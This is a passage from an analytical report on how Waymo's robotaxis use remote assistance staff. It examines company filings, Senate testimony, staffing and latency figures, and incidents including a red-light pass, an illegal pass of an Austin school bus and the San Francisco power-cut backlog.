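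The sequence also shows that one difficulty can involve more than one suggestion. The assistant proposed one path to make room and another to rejoin the road, so someone had to follow the scene between the two proposals. Waymo wrote that in the most ambiguous situations the ADS "takes the lead" by initiating requests. This describes how an exchange begins, but doesn't establish whether the ADS asked for the second suggestion or the assistant offered it unprompted.

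### Delaying, stopping and refusing

In the May 2024 post, Waymo wrote that the ADS "evaluates" an assistant's input, does not rely solely on it and may stop in spite of it when stopping is the safest course. Waymo did not use the words "refuse" or "reject". Its wording allows for several outcomes that the general claim of control tends not to distinguish.

A car can accept a suggestion but delay acting on it until a suitable moment. In the driveway video, for example, the car delayed moving because of a cyclist, then accepted help to clear the street and rejoin the road.

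A car might stop because it has found the suggested path unsafe, or it might accept the path, start driving and then stop for a new obstacle. Either way, it may be in a traffic lane. According to the post, a stopped car may resume by itself or may need Waymo Roadside Assistance, a team that travels to the car, to retrieve it manually. Waymo said on a help page for passengers that support staff would call the car to say whether it could continue. If it could not, they would send the roadside team and show the team's location on the passenger screen.

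If the ADS refused a suggestion, it would follow its own plan or stay where it was until it received a better suggestion. Waymo gave no example of this in 2024. The word "evaluates" suggests that some inputs fail the evaluation, but Waymo did not explain what the test was or what happened to a path that failed it. By February 2026 its wording was firmer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that the ADS could "use or reject" advice, and the company's letter to Markey states that the system was designed to refuse unsafe paths. These statements do not establish whether the software had changed since 2024 or only Waymo's description of it.

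The evaluation probably catches a mistake much more easily when the assistant's path would lead the car into something its sensors can detect, such as a cyclist. The 2020 safety report also describes independent collision-avoidance systems that slow or stop the car if the primary system misses an object in its path. That report covered an earlier generation of cars, but the same principle applies here.

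A wrong answer to a question is harder to catch. Suppose the cones at a roadworks site reserve a lane for oncoming traffic, but the assistant tells the car that the lane is open. If the lane is empty at that moment, the car has little evidence against the answer, because it requested help when it could not interpret the cones. It can still brake when another vehicle appears, but the assistant's answer may decide which lane it uses. In January 2024, a Waymo car had already passed a red light after a remote assistant wrongly told it to proceed.

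Waymo published no figures with the post on how often the ADS delayed or rejected a suggestion, or accepted a wrong one. An outside audit of its remote assistance programme followed in 2025.

### Guidance that lifts a restriction

The driveway example also shows that an assistant can suggest a manoeuvre the car would not ordinarily make. Waymo wrote in the caption that its cars do not traditionally cross private driveways, and said that this one made more room because of the assistant's guidance.

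The car must not have applied all of its usual rules to this suggestion, or it would have rejected the driveway. An assistant must therefore be able to override some rules, though presumably not others, such as the rule against driving into a cyclist. Waymo did not explain which rules an assistant can override. The post does not make clear, for example, whether an assistant can approve driving on a shoulder or crossing a solid line to get around a stopped vehicle.

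Such exceptions make practical sense. A human driver who met a truck on a narrow street would often pull into a driveway, and a car that never did so could leave the street blocked. But the exception leaves the assistant to make part of the judgement about whether the manoeuvre is acceptable. The car's sensors can establish that the driveway is wide enough and empty, but are less likely to establish whether the car is allowed to use it.

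Waymo later added driveways to the places listed in its California filings where its cars could drive. In the operating conditions attached to the January 2024 filing, those places included city streets, parking lots and "other roadways". Waymo's *Advice Letter 0003* (2025), filed in March, listed "parking lots and driveways". The addition does not show that the car in the video went beyond its permit, because "other roadways" is a broad category and Waymo did not identify the street or the state.

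### What the post leaves out

In 2026 Waymo called the post a "detailed outline" of its remote assistance. It was more detailed than anything Cruise had published about its assistants' powers, but it omitted most of the information that an outsider would need to judge how the operation worked at scale:

- how many assistants were on duty, and how many cars they served;
- where they worked;
- how often cars requested help, and how often a reply changed the driving plan;
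- how long messages and replies took;
- what training and licences the assistants had;
- whether an assistant could order a moving car to stop or pull over;
- whether anyone could move a stopped car remotely.

Some of this information was available elsewhere, such as the training outline in the 2018 application, but the post did not bring it together. Senator Markey's office wrote to Waymo's chief executives on 3 February 2026, complaining that Waymo and other companies had provided "little public information" about their remote staff, including whether those staff were in the United States.

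Waymo did not mention any remote means of moving a stopped car in its 2024 explanation, but disclosed one ten months later in its March 2025 filing. In the filing, Waymo divided the work among three teams. Remote Assistance gave cars information and suggestions, the Event Response Team handled complex events and contact with police, and Roadside Assistance went to the scene. According to the filing, staff could help a car route away from an obstruction or make a multi-point turn. Waymo added in a footnote that Event Response agents could "remotely move" a car in very limited circumstances, such as getting it out of a freeway lane and onto the shoulder, but only at very low speed and over a very short distance.

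The corresponding footnote in January 2024 said that the Remote Assistance team did not operate the cars remotely, but the March 2025 footnote omitted this. Waymo may have introduced the function after May 2024, in which case the post was complete on this point when it appeared. The two statements can also both be true if only one of the teams has the tool, or if Waymo does not regard prompting a car to creep forward as operating it. Still, "remotely move" describes human power over a car more directly than anything in the 2024 post.

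Waymo did not list the function among the key updates in its cover letter, which mentioned only further detail about the teams' roles. In its decision of 19 May 2025, CPUC (2025) recorded 23 supportive responses to the filing and no protests.

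## Waymo before the Senate in February 2026

Waymo told California regulators in March 2025 that some of its staff could "remotely move" a car, and nobody protested. Its remote assistance became a national political issue eleven months later, after Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked who the assistance staff were and what they could do. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, submitted written testimony and answered senators' questions on 4 February 2026. On 17 February Ryan McNamara, its global head of operations, sent Markey a ten-page letter, and the company published a short blog post.

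### Markey's questions

Markey wrote to Waymo on 3 February, the day before the hearing. In the letter, published by the Office of Senator Markey, he accepted that remote staff do not directly control a vehicle's steering, brakes or accelerator. But he argued that in practice it can be hard to distinguish operating a vehicle from giving its software specific directives. He compared remote assistants to aircraft dispatchers, who belong to a regulated profession, work on the ground and settle the flight plan jointly with the captain.

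He asked 14 questions and set a deadline of 17 February. The questions covered the assistants' powers, locations, licences and sobriety, the delay in communications, and any crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. He also asked how often remote assistance sessions took place. An anonymous former Waymo remote operator had reportedly said in 2021 that they had to "disengage" the driving system around 30 times a day, while Waymo had reported only 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles of driving in 2020. The two figures may count different events, but only Waymo had the records needed to confirm this.

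Markey was especially worried about staff overseas. He feared that an assistant's view of the street might be out of date by the time a reply reached the car, and that hostile actors might seize a foreign operations centre and gain "driver-like control" of thousands of vehicles. The seriousness of both risks depends largely on whether a car checks instructions before acting on them. A car that rejects unsafe guidance can protect its passengers from outdated or malicious instructions, provided its sensors can detect the danger.

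### Peña's written and spoken testimony

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Hit the Road, Mac* (2026) lists Peña as one of four witnesses at a hearing on a national framework for self-driving vehicles. His six-page *Written Testimony* (Peña, 2026) covers Waymo's safety record, its internal approvals, American jobs and competition with China. He did not mention remote assistance. He wrote that Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles "entirely without a human behind the wheel", which could be true however much help the cars received from people elsewhere.

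Peña also cited an audit of Waymo's safety case, the structured argument that its cars are safe enough to deploy. The auditor, TÜV SÜD, had also examined the remote assistance programme in 2025, but Peña did not mention this. He asked Congress to create a national database of safety data such as crashes and miles travelled, neither of which would show how often people help the cars.

His opening statement did not mention remote staff either, according to *Tesla and Waymo execs testify before Senate panel* (2026), a transcript of the hearing. Another witness, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith, raised the subject first, telling senators that local officials wanted the people who assist driverless vehicles to be in the United States.

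Senator Kim then asked how Waymo guarded against cyberattacks. Peña replied that Waymo shields a car's safety-critical systems from outside connections, so an intruder cannot break in and "drive it remotely". The exchange was about intruders and did not cover what Waymo's own staff could do.

About 20 minutes later, Markey asked about the remote assistance staff. Peña told him that they "provide guidance" and "do not remotely drive the vehicles", according to The Blaze. He said that a car requests guidance in certain situations but is always in charge of the driving task, so the guidance is "just one additional input". When Markey pressed him on where the assistants worked, Peña did not have a breakdown by location. He said that some were in the United States and others abroad, including in the Philippines, according to a news article filed with the Oregon Legislature. Markey responded that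 "having people overseas influencing American vehicles is a safety issue", Daily Dot reported.

The written testimony did not mention that Waymo's cars sometimes request guidance from people, or that some of those people work abroad. Both facts emerged during questioning. In the quoted answers, Peña did not explain what the guidance consisted of, although Waymo had described several kinds in May 2024.

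Koopman went through these answers phrase by phrase the next day. He wrote that being "in charge" of the driving task is not the same as performing all of it. He added that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to a computer, which calculates the torque to send to the wheels, and the person pressing it is still a driver. The comparison shows that calling something an "input" does not settle who is driving. It is less convincing as a description of Waymo's assistants, because a car normally responds to its pedal, and Waymo maintains that its cars do not have to follow an assistant's input.

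Koopman also suggested that a Waymo car might in effect drop to Level 2 automation for the tens of seconds it seeks help. At Level 2 the software steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road and responds to it. An assistant who tells a car the colour of a traffic light does some of that watching. But a Level 2 driver has to supervise continuously and be ready to intervene at once, and an assistant who answers one question does neither. Under J3016, a very similar act, identifying an empty bag and telling the vehicle to proceed, counts as remote assistance.

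Some accounts of the testimony soon differed from Peña's words. Daily Dot reported that he insisted the staff did not drive remotely "most of the time", but that qualification does not appear in the answer quoted elsewhere. In a letter of 16 February asking the Transportation Department to investigate foreign-based staff, Representative Carter wrote that Peña had testified to employing "remote vehicle operators" in the Philippines (Representative Carter's office, 2026).

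Waymo responded to the controversy in a statement quoted by The Autopian, saying that the assistants' role was "never to drive the vehicle remotely". It added that the car often sends them multiple-choice questions to get context. Answering a multiple-choice question gives a person less influence than drawing a path, because the software sets the possible answers.

### McNamara's description of the work

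McNamara's letter is in the same Senate file as Interiano's reply for Aurora. McNamara, a former naval aviator, rejected the comparison with aircraft dispatchers because they monitor a flight throughout, whereas a Waymo agent handles one request, usually within seconds, and returns to a general pool. The difference is real, but it doesn't address Markey's point that dispatchers belong to a regulated profession because they influence a vehicle's safety from a distance, which someone can do in a few seconds.

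According to the letter, an exchange proceeds like this:

1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request. It may do so even when it could confidently proceed, as an extra precaution.
2. Waymo's system assigns the request to a free agent who holds the certification for that type of request.
3. The agent reviews the situation and replies. The average time from request to reply is "a matter of seconds", and the car continues to make its own decisions in the meantime.
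4. The car uses the advice or rejects it.

The tasks range from checking whether a car is empty or clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. A total count of requests would therefore mix housekeeping with decisions about where a car should drive.

Agents must pass a test for each type of request before they handle it live, and access controls block them from tools they are not certified to use. Waymo withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining before the agent returns to live work. All agents also recertify every six months. The company measures agents on correctness and handling time, which can conflict when an unfamiliar scene takes longer to assess.

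McNamara stressed that agents give advice only when a car sends a request and do not monitor cars for situations that need intervention. The Event Response Team has broader duties. Its members respond to collisions, talk to police and passengers, and arrange towing, so some of their work presumably begins with a phone call rather than a request from the software.

When a Waymo car detects a collision, it alerts staff so that they can confirm the collision, but it will pull over whether or not they do. The Cruise car that dragged a woman in October 2023 had also pulled over without waiting for a human reply. McNamara did not explain how a Waymo car establishes that it is safe to move after a collision, or whether an agent could stop it from moving.

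McNamara was more explicit about refusal than Waymo had been in 2024. McNamara said that the ADS "is designed to refuse path suggestions that are unsafe" given real-time conditions, and that Waymo checks that it performs as designed in every software release cycle. The answer on cybersecurity extended this from paths to "any guidance it deems unsafe". Waymo thus relies on refusal to protect against both mistaken agents and intruders who take over an agent's account.

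The letter does not give the number of refusals or describe how Waymo tests them. In the red-light incident of January 2024, a Waymo car accepted an assistant's wrong instruction.

McNamara wrote that the cars resolve a "vast majority" of their requests before an agent provides an answer. Since agents answer within seconds on average, most requests must be very brief. This suggests that Waymo's cars, like Cruise's, request help early. Those requests may still take human effort, because an agent could already be studying the scene when the car cancels the request.

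### The tool for moving a stopped car

Markey asked whether Waymo ever let its staff drive cars remotely. McNamara replied that it had not used remote driving and that there were no humans "who are able to start driving an AV remotely". In the same answer, McNamara described a tool that lets a person get a stopped car to move.

The tool is for a car that has stopped on a high-speed road in the lane next to the shoulder. A specially trained Event Response agent in the United States can prompt the car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. This appears to be the function Waymo mentioned in a footnote to its March 2025 filing. McNamara added the details of the exact speed and fixed steering, and said that as of 17 February 2026 nobody had used the tool outside training.

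At 2 mph a car covers about three feet a second. Moving sideways by one 12-foot lane, in two smooth curves, takes roughly 40 feet of travel, or about 14 seconds. Network delay matters little at that speed, since the car moves only about five inches in 150 milliseconds. The surroundings are still dangerous, because a vehicle approaching at 65 mph covers a quarter of a mile in 14 seconds, and there may be a person or another stopped vehicle on the shoulder. Either the agent or the ADS has to watch for these hazards.

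McNamara did not explain how the tool is consistent with the statement that nobody can start driving a car remotely. Waymo would probably answer that the agent only prompts the movement and the ADS performs it. The wording supports this, and fixed steering angles mean the agent does not steer in real time. Under J3016, the agent would then be giving remote assistance, provided the ADS watches for hazards and can halt or refuse the movement.

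The distinction may not be so clear, because the speed and steering seem to come from the tool instead of the car's own planner. If the planner were working normally, an agent could presumably suggest a path onto the shoulder in the usual way, so the tool may be meant for a car that cannot or does not plan its own way out.

An Event Response agent who had to watch the cameras and stop the car if somebody stepped in front of it would also be in much the same position as the person with the key fob, whom J3016 counts as a remote driver. Three details would settle the matter:

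- whether the agent must keep watching and hold or repeat the command;
- whether the ADS brakes for obstacles during the movement;
- whether the ADS can refuse the prompt altogether.

McNamara's general claim that a car can refuse any guidance it considers unsafe may cover the last of these, but the description of the tool does not mention refusal. It also leaves unclear whether the car must first ask for help. If an agent can use the tool unprompted, the tool is an exception to the rule that staff act only on request.

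Tesla provides the fullest comparison. Karen Steakley, replying to Markey for the company on 26 March, listed a short, low-speed "nudge" forwards or backwards among the commands its operators can send. Steakley distinguished this from "direct vehicle control", which operators may take only as a last resort and never above 10 mph. Waymo's tool is more like the nudge than direct control. Tesla's classification is therefore consistent with Waymo's denial that its staff drive remotely, although Tesla was describing its own product.

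The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that only the Event Response Team "could move a stopped vehicle", which describes the agent as moving the vehicle. Since April 2026, if using the tool counts as remote driving in California, the agent is legally required to have an individual permit and Waymo must report the stop as an immobilization.

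### Seventy agents and 3,000 cars

Until February 2026, Waymo had not included staffing figures in its main explanations of remote assistance. McNamara wrote that the company had four operations centres, one in Arizona, one in Michigan and two in different cities in the Philippines. About 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time. Roughly half the agents, including the whole Event Response Team, were in the United States, and the rest were in the Philippines.

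Seventy remote assistance staff are at work at one time, so the total workforce must be much larger. Covering 70 desks around the clock takes nearly 300 full-time employees. Markey had asked for the number at each location, but McNamara gave only the split between the two countries.

The Philippine agents work through contractors under Waymo's supervision. They need a driving licence recognised in the Philippines, a clean driving record and upper-intermediate English. Waymo also trains them in the road rules where its cars operate, which a Philippine driving test would not cover. Every three months, 45% of all agents take a random drug and alcohol test.

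In its blog post of the same day, Waymo set the 70 agents beside a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drove more than four million miles and provided more than 400,000 rides a week. A week has 168 hours, so 70 continuously staffed positions provide 70 × 168 = 11,760 agent-hours. The average loads are:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles per agent on duty | 3,000 ÷ 70 | about 43 |
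| Miles per agent-hour | 4,000,000 ÷ 11,760 | about 340 |
| Trips per agent-hour | 400,000 ÷ 11,760 | about 34 |

Requests go to a pool of agents, so no agent looks after a fixed group of 43 cars. Many of the 3,000 cars are parked, charging or under repair at any moment. If cars in service average 12 mph, covering four million miles a week takes just under 2,000 of them, or about 28 for each agent on duty. Cruise typically had one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars in 2023.

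The averages also don't show how workload varies among agents or by hour. The 70 agents include Event Response staff, who may spend a long time on a single crash, and agents can take only requests they are certified to handle. Traffic and demand for rides vary through the day, and Waymo did not publish the number of agents by hour. Its mileage and ride figures are minimums, so the real averages were probably a little higher.

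These figures set a rough upper limit on human involvement. The cars drive 340 miles per agent-hour, so even if agents worked without a pause, they could give the cars no more than about 10.6 seconds of attention per mile. At 12 mph a mile takes 300 seconds, which puts the limit at 3.5% of driving time. If Waymo's agents were busy half the time, they would be involved for just under 2% of it. Cruise reported that its cars were in remote sessions 2–4% of the time. The limit would be higher for a faster fleet, since each mile would take less time.

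The staffing figures are therefore consistent with Waymo needing less human help than Cruise did, but they do not show that the difference is large. Waymo could have made this clear by publishing the number and length of its remote assistance sessions.

The ratios describe the fleet in February 2026, when Waymo served six metropolitan areas. By August it had deployed driverless cars in 15 American cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). McNamara had written that the rate of requests per mile was falling and that Waymo would adjust its staffing accordingly, so the February ratios are not a reliable guide to the larger fleet.

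### How much the distance matters

Waymo put its median one-way latency at about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. The car has to send a picture and the agent has to send back an answer, so the network adds about 300 milliseconds to an exchange with an American centre and 500 milliseconds to one with a Philippine centre, not counting the time the agent spends looking and deciding.

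A car travelling at 25 mph covers about 5.5 feet in 150 milliseconds and 9 feet in 250. If an answer takes five seconds, the car could cover more than 180 feet, unless it has slowed or stopped to wait. The agent's thinking time therefore adds much more delay than the extra distance to the Philippines. McNamara defended the overseas centres with a similar argument, adding that the two American centres are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. A message to or from an overseas centre still typically takes 100 milliseconds longer, according to Waymo's own figures.

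Markey had cited research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds could make people drive worse. Such a delay would be a serious problem for anyone steering a Waymo car from Manila or Michigan, and McNamara said Waymo does not use remote driving because of its sensitivity to latency. Delay matters less for an assistant, as long as the car can check each suggestion against current conditions.

Markey had also asked for the average and worst-case delays, broken down by centre. A median leaves out how long the slowest messages took, and those matter most when a network is failing. McNamara gave no worst-case figure but described the precautions. Agents must escalate a request if the delay becomes significant, and a car that cannot keep a stable connection looks for a safe place to pull over. If one centre fails, the system reassigns its work to another.

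### Changes since 2024

Waymo's wording in February 2026 was more defensive than it had been in the May 2024 post and the March 2025 filing.

| Subject | Wording in 2024 and 2025 | Wording in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the work | "Fleet response" in the blog post, "Remote Assistance" in filings | "Remote Assistance" |
| Comparison with other jobs | Like phoning a friend | Unlike aircraft dispatch |
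| What the ADS does with input | "Evaluates" it and may stop | May "use or reject" it |
| Cars managing alone | They resolve most *situations* without assistance | They resolve most *requests* before an agent answers |
| Moving a stopped car | Staff can "remotely move" it | An agent can "prompt" it to move |

Most of these changes make the person's role sound smaller or the car's authority sound firmer. The last change is the most significant, because McNamara did not mention any change to the function. "Prompt" suggests that the car makes the final decision, while "remotely move" suggests that the agent does.

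The new facts were mostly about the workforce, its training and the speed of its connections. McNamara's letter was in some ways less informative about an assistant's ordinary powers than the 2024 post. It described a range from simple checks to path suggestions but did not mention closing a lane or requesting a particular one, both of which the post had described.

### What Waymo withheld

McNamara treated the details requested in three of Markey's questions as confidential. Waymo did not disclose how often remote sessions occurred or what share of them changed a car's driving plan. It also withheld details of crashes and near misses in which remote assistance played a part, and its internal policies, including the number of vehicles per agent and the limits on what agents may do. The confidential ratio must be more detailed than the 43 vehicles per agent that anyone could calculate from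 the blog post. It could be, for example, the staffing Waymo plans for a given city or hour.

McNamara's reasons for withholding the session figures are hard to reconcile. McNamara wrote that the raw number of requests was "not material to understanding the performance of the ADS", but later in the letter listed the same question among those whose answers would reveal trade secrets about the ADS's performance and give competitors "deep insights" into Waymo's engineering progress. Both claims can be true only if the sensitive information is something other than the raw count, such as the share of sessions that changed a car's plan. That share would also be the most useful figure for judging how much the cars depend on people.

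McNamara noted that Waymo does not redact the narratives in its collision reports to NHTSA. Those reports may mention remote assistance, but they would not cover a near miss caused by a remote assistant's wrong answer. Other companies disclosed more on some points. Samuel Wempe, replying for the robotaxi developer Motional, wrote that the company had had no crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a role. Wempe also disclosed that the share of Motional's remote interactions involving unusual static obstacles had fallen from about 90% in 2022 to about 6%.

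McNamara offered to discuss the subject further with Markey's office. Markey instead published a report on all seven companies he had questioned and accused them of "a stunning lack of transparency", Axios reported on 31 March in *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). He called on NHTSA to investigate and, according to his office, began work on a bill to restrict how companies use remote operators.

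## Four incidents that test Waymo's account

In February 2026 Waymo told Senator Markey that its remote assistants usually answer within seconds and that its cars can reject unsafe advice. Four incidents between January 2024 and March 2026 test those claims. In two of them an assistant gave a car a wrong answer and the car acted on it. During a power cut in San Francisco, answers came so slowly that cars blocked junctions. After a shooting in Austin, a police officer had to drive one of Waymo's cars out of the way.

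### A red light in San Francisco, January 2024

Companies must report crashes involving automated vehicles to NHTSA, and the official account of the first incident is Waymo's own report, *Report 30270-6981* (2024). One morning in the first half of January 2024, a Waymo car carrying a passenger was waiting at a junction in San Francisco and set off while facing a red light. As it entered the junction, it detected a moped on the cross street and braked. The moped's rider braked too, fell on the wet road and slid to a stop in front of the car, which had already stopped. The car and the moped did not touch, and nobody reported an injury. Waymo filed the report because its passenger said the moped might be damaged.

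In the crash report, Waymo recorded that the ADS was engaged but did not explain why the car set off or mention a remote assistant. Koopman, in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, attributes the mistake to "an incorrect command from a remote operator". He adds that the rider, who had a green light, presumably fell while reacting to the car. The report includes neither the car's question nor the assistant's reply, so it is unclear whether the assistant misread the light or approved the manoeuvre without checking it.

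The omission weakens McNamara's later point that Waymo leaves the narratives in its federal crash reports unredacted. Anyone who relied on this narrative would conclude that the software had run a red light by itself.

A car's cameras can normally see a red light. Either the software could not make out the signal, or it gave the assistant's instruction more weight than its own reading. The instruction passed any check the software applied. The car's ordinary collision avoidance then stopped it short of the moped, but inside the junction. The rider had to react before knowing whether the car would stop.

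Waymo did not report any change to its software or training in response.

### A school bus in Austin, January 2026

The second wrong answer is much better documented because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the exact question and reply. It published them on 3 March 2026 in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, its preliminary report on case HWY26FH007.

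At about 7:55 am on 12 January, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended its two stop arms, the hinged signs that tell other drivers to wait. The street has no central divider, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

Three vehicles then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent its remote assistance team the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed on the car's right. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it followed, so six vehicles passed the bus in all. There was no crash.

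According to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), the passing traffic prompted the car's query. The NTSB gives only the order of events. If The Star is right, the software may have treated other drivers' illegal passing as evidence that it had misread the bus.

The NTSB has not explained why the assistant answered "No". The assistant worked in Michigan, so the distance to the Philippines played no part. The wording of the question may have contributed, because "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. If the assistant had been asked about each separately, the software could have compared a "No" to the school bus question with the large yellow vehicle it had detected. This design is a guess, since Waymo has not published how its software interprets such an answer.

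Texas officials had already counted at least 19 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, The Star reported, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025. On 10 December Waymo notified NHTSA of a recall to update the software in 3,067 vehicles. It had finished installing the update on 17 November, so the car on East Oltorf Street had presumably been running it for weeks. The car did stop for the bus, but an update to the software's decisions could not prevent a person from overriding them.

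McNamara wrote to Markey about refusal five weeks after the bus incident, and the NTSB first made the assistant's answer public two weeks after that. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, uses the case to question McNamara's assurance.

The investigation is likely to run into 2027 or later. Koopman estimated in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that a final report would take 12 to 24 months. Waymo is a party to the investigation, which also covers a 14 January incident involving a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB later began examining another pass in Austin on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified took place after the update. It is not clear how many of those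 involved a remote assistant.

### Checking a path and checking a fact

Waymo's cars may be good at rejecting a remote assistant's bad path but poor at catching the assistant's factual errors. This is inferred from the reasons a car asks for help, because Waymo has not published the tests that an assistant's input must pass.

When an assistant draws a path around a parked truck, the car can use its sensors to check the path for objects and predict whether anything is about to enter it. The car can repeat these checks many times a second as it moves, and they don't rely on the assistant's judgment. In Waymo's driveway example, an assistant proposed a path, the software detected a cyclist who would soon be in it, and the car waited.

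A factual question is different. The car asks remote staff whether a bus's signals are active because its own evidence is inconclusive, so asking would be pointless if the software accepted only answers that matched its existing estimate. The answer has to be able to change the software's conclusion, which means a wrong answer can change it as easily as a right one.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose assistants answer such questions correctly 98% of the time, and a car's software estimates a 70% chance that the signals are active. In 1,000 such situations, the signals are active in 700, and the assistant wrongly answers "No" in 14 of them. The signals are off in the other 300, and the assistant correctly answers "No" in 294. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is 14 ÷ 308, or about 4.5%. If the software's initial estimate were 99%, the chance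 after a "No" would still be about 67%, and the car should stay where it is.

So the software's ability to refuse an assistant's advice protects a car best when the software is already confident, which is when it has less need for help. The calculation also assumes that the assistant's mistakes are independent of the software's, but the assistant looks through the car's own cameras, and glare or a badly placed vehicle could mislead both.

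The table uses the same reasoning for several kinds of input. Waymo has not published a list, so the entries are inferences about what the sensors could check.

| Input from the assistant | What the car may be able to check | Mistake that could get through |
|---|---|---|
| Follow this path around the truck | Whether anything is on the path or about to enter it | The path uses a place where the car has no right to drive |
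| The light allows you to go | The light's colour, if the view is clear, and any cross traffic | The light is red but the software is unsure of its colour |
| The bus's signals are off | Whether the road ahead is empty | The law requires the car to wait even though the road is empty |
| You may cross this dark junction | Whether other vehicles are approaching | A police officer is holding this line of traffic |

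The school bus incident is the hardest case in the table. Drivers must wait for a school bus partly because a child may step out from behind it, where neither a driver nor a sensor can see, so an empty lane is weak evidence that passing is safe. On East Oltorf Street, a collision check could have shown a clear lane and allowed a manoeuvre that was illegal and dangerous.

McNamara's assurances can be literally true despite both wrong answers, because a car that has accepted false information may not classify the resulting manoeuvre as unsafe. But a reader could easily have taken the letter to mean that an assistant's mistake cannot send a car into danger, and the moped incident contradicts that.

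Waymo could reduce the risk by requiring two assistants to agree before a car passes a possible school bus, or by having the software repeat the question when the answer contradicts strong evidence. A 4.5% risk, like that of active signals in the example above, might be tolerable for an oddly placed cone but far too high for a school bus. But either precaution would make the car wait longer, and the San Francisco power cut showed that delays across a whole fleet can cause problems.

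### The San Francisco power cut, December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation owned by the electricity company PG&E cut power to nearly a third of its San Francisco customers, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes first sends a confirmation request asking an assistant to verify that it may cross. Fortune (2025) described some cars stopped at the dark lights with their hazard lights flashing and others stopped in the middle of the junction.

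The fullest account is a filing to the CPUC, in which Waymo (2026) answered a judge's questions on 30 January. It gives this timeline:

| Time on 20 December | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 pm | Waymo's fleet detects the first dark signals |
| About 3 pm | Waymo begins returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise well above normal and answers slow down |
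| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up its efforts to park the cars or call them back |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the CPUC's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. Together, these stops lasted at least 53 hours. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest someone had to retrieve it. Waymo cautioned that the total number of stops included ordinary traffic delays as well as stops at dark signals, and that it could not always tell whether an assistant's help had been necessary.

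Some later accounts confuse the number of stops with the number of cars. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice as many as Waymo had in the area. The SFCTA's figure of at least 63 manual retrievals is consistent with Waymo's percentages.

#### Waiting for permission

Waymo wrote in the filing that its cars handle uncertainty at such junctions cautiously, so "they wait until their requests are addressed" by assistants. Waymo admits its cars' dependence on assistants more plainly here than in its other accounts. McNamara wrote 18 days later that a car continues to make its own decisions while a request is open, but at a dark junction it could decide to wait for a person's permission to continue.

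Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who later testified alongside Peña, repeated an argument in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car is arguably Level 3 instead of Level 4 if it pauses in an active traffic lane to wait for help in a way a human driver would not. A Level 3 system depends on a person who is ready to take over. Smith wants the engineering standard, J3016, to set a minimum for what counts as an acceptable stopped state.

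Waymo's description of how often its cars ask for confirmation also changed. Three days after the power cut, the company wrote in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), that a car "may occasionally request a confirmation check" at a dark signal. On 9 January its lawyer, Jack Stoddard, told a CPUC judge that Waymo had designed the procedure with a bias towards requesting confirmation, according to the transcript in CPUC's *Prehearing Conference* (2026). Both Waymo and Stoddard attributed the procedure to the company's caution during its early deployment. By December 2025 Waymo had hundreds of cars in one city, so a precaution suited to a small fleet could produce a large number of requests.

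#### Why the answers were slow

Waymo first blamed both the size of the power cut and the network. In an email quoted by LightSource, a spokesperson said the outage's "impact on local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations. In the blog post and the January filing, Waymo attributed the backlog to the number of requests and no longer mentioned connectivity. Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026) nonetheless reported that the outage had knocked out cellular networks.

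The published figures do not fully explain the backlog. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. If every crossing had required a confirmation that took an assistant half a minute, the total would have been about 58 hours of work (7,000 × 0.5 ÷ 60). In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time, enough to do that work in under an hour, and the crossings were spread over a much longer period.

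The assistants also had to help cars in other cities, and Waymo has not said how many were working that day or how many were certified for this type of request. Even so, one normal request per crossing should not have overwhelmed a team of that size. Either the answers took much longer than usual, the cars sent far more than one request per crossing, or a failing network delayed the messages.

Before Waymo explained the event, Smith considered three possible causes: the cars had lost contact with their assistants, they had rejected everything the assistants suggested, or Waymo had managed its queue of requests badly. The filing doesn't support mass refusals, since Waymo described cars waiting for answers, not rejecting them. Poor queue management is more plausible. Smith saw in footage that some robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing one car might have required moving another first. A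 system that treats each request separately could send an assistant to a car that has nowhere to go.

A car stuck behind another Waymo may also request help, which lengthens the queue of requests and keeps the first car waiting. This feedback would explain how a manageable number of dark signals led to more requests than staff could handle, although Waymo has not published the data needed to confirm it.

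#### The effect on emergency services

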